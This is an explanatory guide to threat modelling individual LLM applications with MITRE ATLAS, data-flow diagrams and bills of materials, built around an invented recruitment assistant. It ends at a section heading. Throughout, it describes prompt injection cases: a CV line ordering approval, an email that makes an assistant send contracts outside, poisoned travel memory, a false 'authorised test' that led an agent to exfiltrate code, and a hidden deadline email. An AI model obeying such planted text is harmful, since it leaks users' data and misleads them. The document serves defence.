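# Threat modelling for individual LLM applications with MITRE ATLAS, attack trees and abuse cases

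## What a threat model is and why each LLM application needs its own

A threat model is a written record of what a system is, what can go wrong with it, what its builders do about that, and whether they have done enough. Microsoft engineers were writing about threats to their own products in 1999, and the practice has since spread through the software industry. Threat modelling now has to cover applications that contain a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of writing to take in text and produce more of it. The same LLM can sit inside a help-desk chatbot, a contract summariser and an assistant that answers email, and an attacker who tricks it gains something different in each. So a useful threat model describes one application, meaning one released system with its own LLM version, prompts, tools, data and users.

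Most threat modelling follows four questions, which fifteen practitioners set down in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*. "What are we working on?" is answered with a description of the system, often a drawing of its parts and the data moving between them. "What can go wrong?" covers attacks, misuse and accidents. "What are we going to do about it?" requires a decision on each of these. Adam Shostack, a security consultant who worked out the questions between 2006 and 2014 and helped to write the manifesto, says the risk can be mitigated, eliminated, accepted or transferred to someone else. The manifesto's last question is "Did we do a good enough job?", but Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, keeps the older wording, "Did we do a good job?", partly because "good enough" is hard to assess.

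To list what might go wrong in a system, people need to describe it precisely enough, and LLM applications have some parts that ordinary software lacks.

### The parts of an LLM application

The LLM is often the part of an application that the organisation controls least, because a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs it and rents out access. The application's builder adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that set out the LLM's job and its limits. Many applications also retrieve documents by searching a store of files or the web when a question comes in, then add the passages they find to the LLM's input. Some keep a memory, a set of notes that carries over from one session to the next. Tools are functions that the LLM can call, for instance to query a database or send an email. The output channels may be a chat window, an outgoing message, or a file that another program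 reads.

An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe agents as working in a loop in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. The LLM receives the system prompt and the user's request. The application may then retrieve documents, and the LLM may reason in writing about what to do next. The LLM then generates a tool call, which is text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the LLM's input for the next round.

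The LLM only writes a request to send an email, and other code carries out the request or refuses it. A builder can enforce rules in that code.

The LLM's input has no such division. The builder's instructions, the user's question, a web page and a tool's reply are all joined into one stretch of text. Markers show where each part begins and ends, but nothing forces the LLM to treat the parts differently. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the data to the database separately from the command, so that the engine never runs the data. But an LLM only predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens so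 far, whoever wrote them.

LLM developers train their models to give some sources more authority than others. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises vendor documents that give the application builder's prompt high authority, the user's message medium authority, and web pages, uploaded files and tool results none. A trained LLM only tends to follow this ranking, and attackers look for text that makes it do otherwise.

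### Prompt injection and the state of the defences

Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions. Damianakis and Psounis define it by writing the LLM's input as a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is everything the LLM should treat only as data, such as retrieved documents, tool results and memory. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and puts the hostile text in u. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in d and may never use the application. David C gives an example of indirect injection in a system that scores CVs for recruiters. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the LLM to approve the CV for interview, and the LLM acts on the line as if the recruiter had written it.

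People often confuse injection with jailbreaking. A jailbreak aims to make an LLM produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, and it works just as well with no application around the LLM. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor breaks none of the LLM developer's safety rules, but it is still an injection because it overrides the shop's instructions. What counts as a successful attack therefore depends partly on what the application is for.

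An ordinary injection ends with the session, but one stored in memory lasts longer. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes how researchers at the security firm Forcepoint hid text on a web page that a travel assistant's browser tool would fetch. The assistant stored the attacker's fake booking provider as a trusted fact and recommended it when the user later asked for travel advice.

An LLM can respond differently to the same text on different tries, so whether a given injection works is partly a matter of chance. Damianakis and Psounis therefore describe the attacker as searching for the text with the highest probability of producing the desired response. Tests of defences estimate either that probability or how it grows with repeated tries, and the two figures are easy to confuse.

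Success rates for individual prompt injection attempts have become low. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 LLMs, mostly from 2025. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom do. By autumn 2026, attacks from that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Anthropic reported no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder.

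But these were largely old attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 LLM agents develop new injections together, with up to 320 tries per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven LLMs they attacked, withstood the first 150 tries in 87% of 100 scenarios and all 320 in 66%. None of the other six held out in more than 10% of scenarios.

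This test was harsher than real use in some ways. The researchers switched off the protections that Google runs outside the LLM, and the planted instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant tool calls, which an LLM has less reason to refuse than an order to steal data. But the result depended heavily on which model was attacking. When any of three weaker Gemini models played the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every scenario for 150 tries. The 87% figure applies to the best attacker of late 2026 and will probably fall as attackers get better LLMs.

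Many applications use an LLM that is older or cheaper than the most resistant one. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes models as old as Claude 3 Haiku, an average of 19.6% of attack runs ended in compromise.

Controls outside the LLM have worked better, at least on narrow tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that ran direct injection campaigns of 500 rounds. Every defence that relied on the LLM eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds, while an output filter prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. Output filters suit cases where the builder knows in advance what must not get out. Restricting what an agent can do is more general but has greater drawbacks. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, and some of those that restrict the agent's actions increased computation up to threefold, while others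 refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

David C concludes that injection may never be completely fixed and that builders should work on reducing its likelihood and impact. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives similar advice in its August 2026 list for LLM applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises builders to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the LLM's instructions, and to limit what the LLM may do and where its output can go, both of which are set by the application.

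### One LLM in two applications

Suppose two teams in the same company use the same version of the same LLM, and one injection gets through in each application.

One team has built a chatbot that answers questions about a shop's opening hours and returns. It has a system prompt and a chat window, but it has no tools and cannot look anything up. Only the user can inject instructions, and the output goes back to that same user. A successful injection might make the chatbot write something offensive, promise a refund the shop does not offer, or print its system prompt. This could embarrass the company, and a password left in the system prompt would make it worse, but the immediate result is text on the attacker's own screen.

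The other team has built an assistant that reads an employee's inbox, searches old mail and sends replies. Anyone who knows the employee's address can put text into the LLM's input. An attacker sends a message containing instructions. When the employee later asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the LLM reads those instructions along with the rest of the mail. It generates a search for contracts, then a call that sends the results to an outside address. The surrounding code runs both calls because the assistant is meant to search and send mail, and the employee gets a normal-looking summary.

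Both parts of this story have precedents. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025, let attackers extract data without the victim clicking anything. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which attacks had to stay concealed to succeed. In one scenario, a fake marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. That attack leaked no data, but the user would still have missed the deadline.

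By David C's rule, the potential impact of an attack on an application with tools is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. An attacker could do nothing through the chatbot but could reach the employee's mailbox through the assistant. Forcepoint makes the same distinction in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), describing a browser AI that can only summarise as low-risk and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments as a high-impact target.

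The likelihood differs too, even though the LLM is the same. An attacker can send the assistant one email after another. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the probability that at least one of 200 worked would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The likelihood also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards on.

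A company-wide risk list would probably rate prompt injection "high" for both applications. That rating overstates the danger for the chatbot. It is accurate for the assistant but nearly useless, because it leaves out what the team could change, such as whether the assistant can write to outside addresses without asking. *MATRA* (2026), which proposes a threat modelling method for agents, identifies the same gap in enterprises, which lack a systematic way to ground threats in one deployed workflow and to trace a path from a harm to the specific tool, memory or document that would let it happen. To look for such paths, a team could use the threat model in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), which treats the LLM as an untrusted component, assumes that an injection has succeeded, and examines whether the surrounding code would run the resulting call. The answer depends on the application's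 own tools and permissions, so a general list can't provide it.

Lists are still useful for prompting a review. In 2026, OWASP moved "excessive agency", meaning more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job requires, from sixth place to third on its list. That is a sensible reason for any team whose agent has collected tools over time to review them.

Threat modelling each application is a lot of work to defend against an attack with few public victims. OWASP noted that prompt injection would not make its top ten if recorded incidents alone decided the ranking, which it explains by the resources teams put into preventing the attacks. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections on the public web between November 2025 and February 2026, though neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The likelihood of an attack is hard to estimate from data like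 this, but the effort can be matched to the possible damage. A threat model for the opening-hours chatbot might fill a page, and the email assistant deserves a good deal more.

Separate threat models may also miss threats that arise between applications, for example when one agent's output becomes another's input. Shostack acknowledges that some practitioners worry about such threats, but argues that the wider an analysis gets, the smaller the share of its findings that anyone can act on. A workable compromise is to treat the other application as an outside source of text, no more trustworthy than a web page.

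### Methods for finding what can go wrong

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE, the most common general method of threat modelling, in 1999. A team checks each part of a system for six kinds of threat (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege), whether or not the system contains an LLM. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine describes STRIDE as one of the most successful methods.

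Three other methods fit an LLM application more closely. A technique walk checks each entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to find which known attacks apply to the application and in what form. An attack tree starts from one thing an attacker wants, such as a copy of the employee's mail, and branches into the ways of getting it, which shows where one control would block several routes. An abuse case is a short description of who might use the application to cause harm and how. That person can be an authorised user who, without injecting anything, asks the assistant to write a convincing fake invoice.

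## Describing the application: parts, data flows, trust boundaries and assets

Technique walks, attack trees and abuse cases all start from a description of the application, and a part missing from the description will probably be missing from the analysis too. The team first lists the application's parts, draws the data moving between them and marks where trust changes. It then lists what is worth protecting, decides who or what could do harm, and rates how bad each harm would be. *MATRA* follows much the same order, starting from design documents, source code and deployment settings.

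The example in this section is an invented recruitment assistant at a mid-sized company. Applicants upload CVs through the careers page. When a recruiter asks for an assessment of the candidates for a post, the assistant reads each CV, retrieves the job description and writes a score to the applicant database. It then books interviews with the strongest candidates and emails them. An outside provider hosts the LLM. The assistant is an agent and does not ask the recruiter to approve each step.

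### The baseline record

The baseline record is the dated list of parts, versions and permissions that the threat model describes. The team will need it again later to spot changes. For the invented recruitment assistant it might look like this:

| Part | Entry on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of recruitment; the internal tools team maintains the code |
| Users | 12 recruiters with company accounts; applicants supply CVs but cannot log in |
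| LLM | Hosted by an outside provider; version dated 15 September 2026 |
| System prompt | Version 14, with its hash; contains the scoring criteria |
| Retrieval source | Job descriptions, which any hiring manager can edit |
| Memory | None between sessions |
| CV tool | Reads any file in the upload folder |
| Applicant database tool | Looks up applicants and writes scores; uses an older HR account that can read and edit every record |
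| Calendar tool | Reads free times and creates events in recruiters' calendars |
| Email tool | Sends from the recruitment address to any recipient, without approval |
| Output channels | Recruiters' chat window, applicant database, calendars, email |

The date on the LLM matters because providers often use a general model name for whichever version is newest, so that name alone would not identify the version the team analysed. The hash is a short code computed from the system prompt file. It changes whenever the file does, so the team can detect edits without copying the prompt into every report.

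Tools need the most detail. Many agents connect to tools through servers that other companies run, often using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that an MCP server is more than an installed package, because it also supplies the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, which affect what the agent decides to do. A supplier could therefore change an agent's behaviour by rewriting a description, without any change to the application's own code. The record should include each tool's version and a hash of its description.

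*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a more formal record for agents. The record's fields include the scope of each credential, which actions need human approval, how long memory lasts, and what the application logs. Builders can mark a field "unknown", which is better than leaving it out because a reviewer can see what still needs checking.

### AI bills of materials

A team can generate part of this inventory as a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An organisation can use it to quickly check whether it uses a component with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets.

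In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in other countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, replacing a 2021 version. The new elements apply to all software, though Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

For those additions, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list in May, building on an outline from June 2025. It contains about 50 elements in seven groups, covering the bill of materials itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. Threat modellers can use several of them directly, such as the model's version and the data flows to outside services. But the list has no separate element for what each tool is allowed to do. The working group also considered an element for the system's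 autonomy, which it thought could help in assessing the impact of a compromise, but decided against it.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, that a list with no mandatory elements can't serve as a minimum. They also think some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. In their view, an AIBOM must include or accompany a full SBOM covering the software that runs the agent and connects its tools.

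The two main file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are expanding in this direction. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a release candidate that adds a profile for cloud services and updates the AI and dataset profiles. Agent security is planned for a later candidate. Version 2.0 of OWASP's CycloneDX has been announced for autumn 2026. It would let a team record trust boundaries, data flows and whole threat models in a form that other tools can read, and record what an agent may do alongside what people have observed it doing.

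Dutta and Moharir compared their AgentRiskBOM with existing types of bill of materials across 16 capabilities. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, AIBOMs 1.5 and ordinary SBOMs 1. They chose the capabilities themselves, so the totals were bound to favour their design. The individual gaps are more informative. None of the existing types had a dedicated field for tool permissions, credential scope or human approval.

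Even the fields that do exist are often empty. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Coverage was under 20% for the section on topics such as training data, limitations and safety risks, and only 211 of the models had a description with real content. The generator may be part of the problem, because the score for general metadata hardly varied between models. Either way, a team that downloads a model should expect to research much of this information itself.

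For the invented recruitment assistant, an AIBOM could list the LLM's name and version and the software packages around it. Someone would still have to write the rows on tools, permissions and approvals by hand.

### Hosted, self-hosted and trained LLMs

An organisation that calls a hosted LLM knows the model's name and version but cannot inspect its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The G7 group advises entering the hash as "unknown" in this case. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to a versioned service. Without one, the customer depends on the provider's announcements and contract. The customer also sends data to the provider, so the record should state what data the provider receives, how long it keeps them and whether it trains on them.

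An organisation that hosts an LLM can compute the model file's hash itself and notice if someone replaces the file. But it also becomes responsible for the servers and the software that loads the model, and it risks downloading a malicious file. Erfan and colleagues cite earlier work that found unsafe model files and suspicious configuration files in public repositories.

Training or fine-tuning an LLM adds the training data to the list. Suppose the invented company fine-tuned an LLM on its past hiring decisions. Anyone who could edit those decisions could influence future scores, and the LLM might repeat details about former applicants. The record would then need to include each dataset's source, who has access to it, and which version went into each training run.

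### Data flows and trust boundaries

A data-flow diagram shows the processes that handle data, the stores that hold data, the outside parties, and arrows for the data moving between them. A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts trusted to different degrees, and modellers usually draw it as a dashed line across an arrow. The main arrows for the invented recruitment assistant are these:

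| From | To | What moves | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | CV folder | CV file | Public internet to company |
| CV folder | LLM's input | CV text | Applicant's text to company's instructions |
| Job description store | LLM's input | Job description | Hiring manager's text to company's instructions |
| Application | LLM provider | The LLM's whole input | Company to provider |
| LLM provider | Application's code | Text and tool calls | LLM's output to code that acts on it |
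| Application's code | Applicant database | Look-ups and scores | Assistant to HR account |
| Application's code | Recruiters' calendars | Interview bookings | Assistant to staff accounts |
| Application's code | Any email address | Messages | Company to public internet |

The boundary around CV text is easy to draw but hard to enforce, because the LLM receives the CV and the company's instructions as one stretch of text. Once a CV is in the input, the team should treat the output as if the applicant could have written it. Ordinary code can't reliably check anything until the LLM returns a tool call. The diagram needs separate boxes for the LLM and the code that runs its calls, because a single box marked "AI assistant" hides where that check can happen.

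The arrows also show which parts an attacker could connect. A stranger can put text into the LLM's input, the database tool can reach every applicant's record, and the email tool can write to anyone. No single row of the baseline record looks alarming, but together the rows could let a stranger obtain other people's data.

### Assets and threat sources

An asset is anything whose loss, exposure or alteration would hurt the organisation or other people. Trust is easier to overlook than databases or passwords. MATRA's worked example lists a small business's customers as an asset because an attacker who controlled the business's agent could send them fraudulent messages in the owner's name.

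A team can use the AI Defense Matrix as a checklist. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu drew up this grid of eight types of AI asset for security managers. According to Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI*, one type is the data an application handles as it runs, including prompts, retrieved documents and memory, and another covers agents' identities, credentials and permissions. Both apply to the invented recruitment assistant, even though the company trains no models.

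The team then asks who or what could harm these assets. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US standards institute published in 2012, sorts threat sources into four types:

- **Adversarial** sources are people, groups, organisations or states that mean to do harm. NIST rates their capability, their intent and how specifically they target the organisation.
- **Accidental** sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work.
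- **Structural** sources are failures of equipment or software.
- **Environmental** sources are disasters and failures of outside infrastructure, such as a power cut.

NIST rates the last three types by how widely their effects would spread. An LLM's own errors do not fit neatly into this scheme. MATRA counts them as accidental and always includes them for agents that act without confirmation, since a wrong tool call can do damage without an attacker.

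A team can't analyse every threat source, so MATRA keeps only those with a credible motive and a way into the system. In the invented example, applicants qualify because they want high scores and control what their CVs say. Fraudsters can use the CV upload page to go after personal data. Recruiters have legitimate access and might look up someone they know. Harm can also be accidental, for example if a hiring manager pastes the wrong criteria into a job description or the LLM mixes up two applicants with the same name.

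A foreign intelligence service could also upload a CV, but the team leaves this attacker out of the threat model because it would have little interest in this company's applicants. A defence contractor with the same assistant should include it.

### Rating the impact

The usual ratings cover confidentiality (only authorised people can see the asset), integrity (nobody alters it improperly) and availability (it is there when people need it). The people responsible for each asset judge how bad losing each property would be. MATRA uses three grades: low for limited harm and easy recovery, moderate for noticeable losses that take effort to repair, and high for major harm with slow or impossible recovery.

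These grades measure harm to the business, but in recruitment much of the harm falls on applicants. NIST's guide does count harm to individuals, including identity theft and the loss of personal information. However, its example of "high" harm to individuals is loss of life or life-threatening injury, so under a literal reading a leak of thousands of CVs would be only "moderate" for the people in them. The invented company keeps the three grades and also uses "high" for any serious harm to an applicant that the company could not undo.

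| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Reason for the highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVs and applicant records | High | High | Moderate | The company cannot recall leaked personal data |
| Scores | Moderate | High | Low | A false score could cost someone a job unnoticed |
| Recruitment email address | Low | High | Low | Applicants would believe a fraudulent message |
| System prompt and criteria | Moderate | High | Low | One change could distort every score |
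| Credentials for tools and LLM | High | Moderate | Moderate | A thief could bypass the assistant altogether |
| Recruiters' calendars | Low | Low | Low | Staff could rebook the interviews |

Each rating is the worst case across the threat sources. Some teams will want separate ratings for attacks and accidents, which can differ a lot. In MATRA's example, the loss of credentials has a high rating in an attack and a low rating in an accident.

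Ratings on coarse scales tend to cluster at the top. Five of the six invented assets have at least one "high", and eight of the nine harmful scenarios in MATRA's example are rated high. The ratings justify dropping the calendars from further analysis but are too coarse to rank the remaining assets. Ranking them requires an estimate of how likely each harm is, which depends on the routes an attacker could take.

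### Where the description goes wrong

The most common errors come from recording what the builders intended instead of what the application contains. A developer may connect an extra tool for a test and forget to remove it, or the operator of an MCP server may add a function that nobody at the company asked for. Neither will appear in the design documents. The application normally sends the LLM a list of available tools with its request, so the team can log that list and compare it with the baseline record.

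Permissions are harder to see because tools often inherit them from existing accounts. In the invented example, the database tool only needs to look up the applicants for one post and write their scores. To save time, the developers connected it through an older HR account, which gave it access to every record. A design document would describe the tool as writing scores, and the team would find its real limits by checking the account's rights in the database.

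A diagram can leave out data flows. In MATRA's example, an agent's command-line tool ran inside a container with no network access, but its messaging tool ran outside the container and could still send data out. A diagram showing the whole agent inside one "sandbox" box would have missed this. To check a diagram, the team can follow one real request through the logs and see whether every step matches an arrow.

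That check needs logs, and many agents keep poor ones. Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents on whether their records would let someone reconstruct an incident. Coding agents did best, averaging 35 out of 100, while agents built around document retrieval averaged 21. The scoring formula is their own, so the exact numbers mean little, but a team may well have to switch on logging before it can confirm its own description. A better format would not solve this, since Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that AgentRiskBOM depends on accurate declarations and so misses any tool that nobody declares.

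## MITRE ATLAS and the technique walk

Once a team has described its application, it can compare the description with the attacks on other AI systems listed in MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS entries come from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, which attack systems with the owners' permission (MITRE, 2023). In one early entry, an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority led to losses of more than $77 million.

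A technique walk through the whole catalogue is slow, but it makes the team consider attacks they would not have thought of.

### How the catalogue is built

A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as initial access or exfiltration (getting data out). A technique is a way of achieving a tactic. Each technique has an identifier, such as AML.T0051 for LLM Prompt Injection. Some techniques have sub-techniques, which for prompt injection are direct (AML.T0051.000), indirect (AML.T0051.001) and triggered (AML.T0051.002). In triggered injection, a user's action or an event in the victim's systems sets off the hostile text.

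Version 2026.07 of the MITRE *ATLAS* (2026) data file lists 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers ways of getting to use or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a copy of the target model to practise on.

A single attack usually combines several techniques. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a test by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, on an internal AI assistant that managed a company's source code. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant then copied the company's sensitive code to that repository, which it could do because GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites.

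A threat modeller could break this attack into three ATLAS techniques. The false story about an authorised test is a direct prompt injection. Making the assistant copy the code is AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), and sending the code out is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086). Each step is a possible place for a control. A list of approved websites was a control on the third step, and it failed because the attackers could open an account on an approved site.

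ATLAS also contains mitigations, whose identifiers begin with AML.M, and case studies, which describe an incident or demonstration in terms of the techniques involved. For example, AML.CS0030 is about "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a victim's account with an AI provider and resell the access. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue, links AML.T0086 to a mitigation about permissions for agents' tools. The mitigations are general advice, so the team still has to work out how to apply that one to its own email tool.

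Two other fields help a team sort the techniques. The platform field shows whether a technique concerns predictive AI (models that classify or forecast), generative AI, agentic AI or ordinary enterprise systems, and many techniques have more than one of these tags. The maturity field shows the strongest evidence that the technique works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- **Feasible** means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034), which means running up a victim's AI bill, is at this level.
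- **Demonstrated** means that a red team exercise or a demonstration has shown the technique to work on a realistic AI system. Indirect prompt injection is at this level.
- **Realized** means that an attacker has used the technique in a real incident. Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) is at this level.

### Growth and monthly releases

ATLAS launched with 30 techniques, 13 case studies and 16 tactics, 14 of which came directly from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). Version 5.0.0, released in autumn 2025, had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, gives the figures for November 2025, and AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archive of MITRE's data file, gives those for May 2026.

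| Date | Data version | Tactics | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 2.0.0 | 16 | 30 |
| Autumn 2025 | 5.0.0 | 15 | 66 |
| November 2025 | 5.1.0 | 16 | 84 |
| May 2026 | 2026.05 | 16 | 101 |

EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), published in August by a company that certifies security professionals, gives different totals, with 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques. A team reporting its ATLAS coverage should therefore count the entries in the data file it used and state the version.

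The number of techniques in ATLAS rose by 35, or about half, between autumn 2025 and May 2026. Much of the growth came from adding attacks on agents that researchers already knew about. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, had collected these in its own open-source matrix and worked with MITRE to adapt them for ATLAS.

Version 5.0.0 was the first release to include the results. It added AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that keeps affecting an agent's later behaviour, and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. Other new entries covered finding out what tools an agent has, changing its configuration and stealing the credentials stored there. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to AI Agent Tool Invocation because the industry had largely stopped talking about plugins.

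The 2026 releases covered agents' supply chains in more detail. An entry from March, AML.T0010.005, covers attackers who compromise the tools that agents use. MITRE notes that attackers have already used a poisoned MCP server to steal private data, and cites a report about a backdoor in an email tool for the Postmark service. An entry from April covers attackers who collect agents' configuration files from public places, because the files can contain passwords, system prompts and lists of tools.

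Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. CTID is the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE centre that works with companies. Sixteen organisations contributed to this phase of the work, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several large banks. The project produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and added a filter to the ATLAS website so users can sort techniques by maturity.

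Frequent ATLAS releases cause a small practical problem because names change. AML.T0020 was "Poison Training Data" in version 2026.05 and "Training Data Poisoning" in version 2026.07, where another entry still uses the old name. The team should record the identifier and the ATLAS version beside each verdict. After a later release, the team may need to repeat part of the walk, and it can use the recorded version to find which entries are new.

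### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE has also started to publish quick reports on major incidents. In February 2026 it analysed attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without a person supervising each step. The investigators matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the order in which the attackers used them, and then looked for "chokepoint" techniques, on which the attackers relied (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*).

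A third-party wiki page, *MITRE ATLAS*, gives the number of new techniques in the report as seven and mentions a case study on OpenClaw control interfaces that their owners had left exposed. In the same month, VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found OpenClaw add-ons, called "skills", that looked like ordinary automation packages but contained backdoors and password stealers, according to Help Net Security.

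The idea of a chokepoint is useful to a team with a much more ordinary agent. If most attacks on an application have to pass through one technique, a control there does more good than several controls elsewhere. A plain technique walk considers one technique at a time, so it won't find the chokepoint. The investigators found theirs by drawing the sequence of steps.

### The walk, step by step

The team needs the baseline record, the data-flow diagram, the list of threat sources and a copy of the ATLAS data. At least one person should know the code and another should know security. If each of 101 techniques took five minutes, the walk would last more than eight hours, so most teams will want to group some entries. One line can cover the many techniques under Reconnaissance and Resource Development that happen entirely on the attacker's side, such as renting servers or buying a domain name.

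For each remaining technique, the team first asks what access an attacker would need, which the ATLAS description usually makes clear. RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) requires the ability to change the documents that an application retrieves. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding retrieved documents to an LLM's input.) Indirect prompt injection only requires a way to get text into the LLM's input.

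The team then looks for that access on the data-flow diagram by tracing the arrows back from the relevant part to see whether they lead to any of the threat sources. Access gained in an earlier step also counts. For example, a stranger who could not otherwise edit the invented company's job descriptions can do so with a hiring manager's stolen password. ATLAS lists the use of stolen accounts as a separate technique (Valid Accounts, AML.T0012).

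For techniques that start from a compromised LLM, the team should always assume that an injection has worked, as *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* does, and ask what the surrounding code would then allow. AI Agent Tool Invocation, for instance, requires an attacker who can already influence what the LLM writes. If the team argues that its LLM resists injection, it will mark this technique and everything that follows from it as impossible.

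If an attacker can get the necessary access, the team writes down the attack vector, which is the technique as it would happen in this application. For example, the technique "prompt injection" could become the attack vector "an applicant hides instructions in white text in an uploaded CV", which a developer can test.

Finally, the team records one of five verdicts, with a reason:

| Verdict | When it fits | What the reason should contain |
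|---|---|---|
| Applies and open | A threat source has the access and no control stops the attack | The arrow or account that the attacker would use |
| Applies and controlled | A threat source has the access, but a control blocks or limits the attack | The control and the date of its last test |
| Not reachable | No threat source can get the access | The entry in the baseline record that rules it out |
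| Provider's responsibility | Only the LLM's provider can prevent the attack | The contract or document that covers it |
| Unknown | The team lacks the facts to decide | Who will find out, and by when |

"Applies and controlled" is the verdict that is easiest to award too generously. Suppose the system prompt of the fictional recruitment assistant tells the LLM to ignore instructions in CVs. That makes an injection less likely to succeed, but in the 2026 evaluation of injection defences, every defence that relied on the LLM eventually failed. The team should record the instruction as a partial measure and leave the verdict as open.

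The verdict "not reachable" goes out of date fastest because it depends on the diagram, and a new tool or document source can make it false without anyone touching the threat model. The reason given for it should therefore point to a specific entry in the baseline record, so that when the entry changes, the team knows which verdicts to reopen.

"Provider's responsibility" means only that someone else has to prevent the attack. If the provider's model has a hidden flaw, the invented company still has to deal with false scores and angry applicants.

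The technique walk adapts an approach from *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*, a guide by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The guide follows Shostack's four questions and combines theory with evidence when a team asks what can go wrong. In the walk, the theory comes from checking techniques against the data-flow diagram to see what the design would let an attacker do. The evidence is what attackers or testers have done, recorded in the case studies, outside reports and the application's own logs. Without evidence, the team has a long list of attacks that nobody may ever try, but relying only on evidence would leave out attacks that nobody has tried yet.

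### Ten techniques for the invented recruitment assistant

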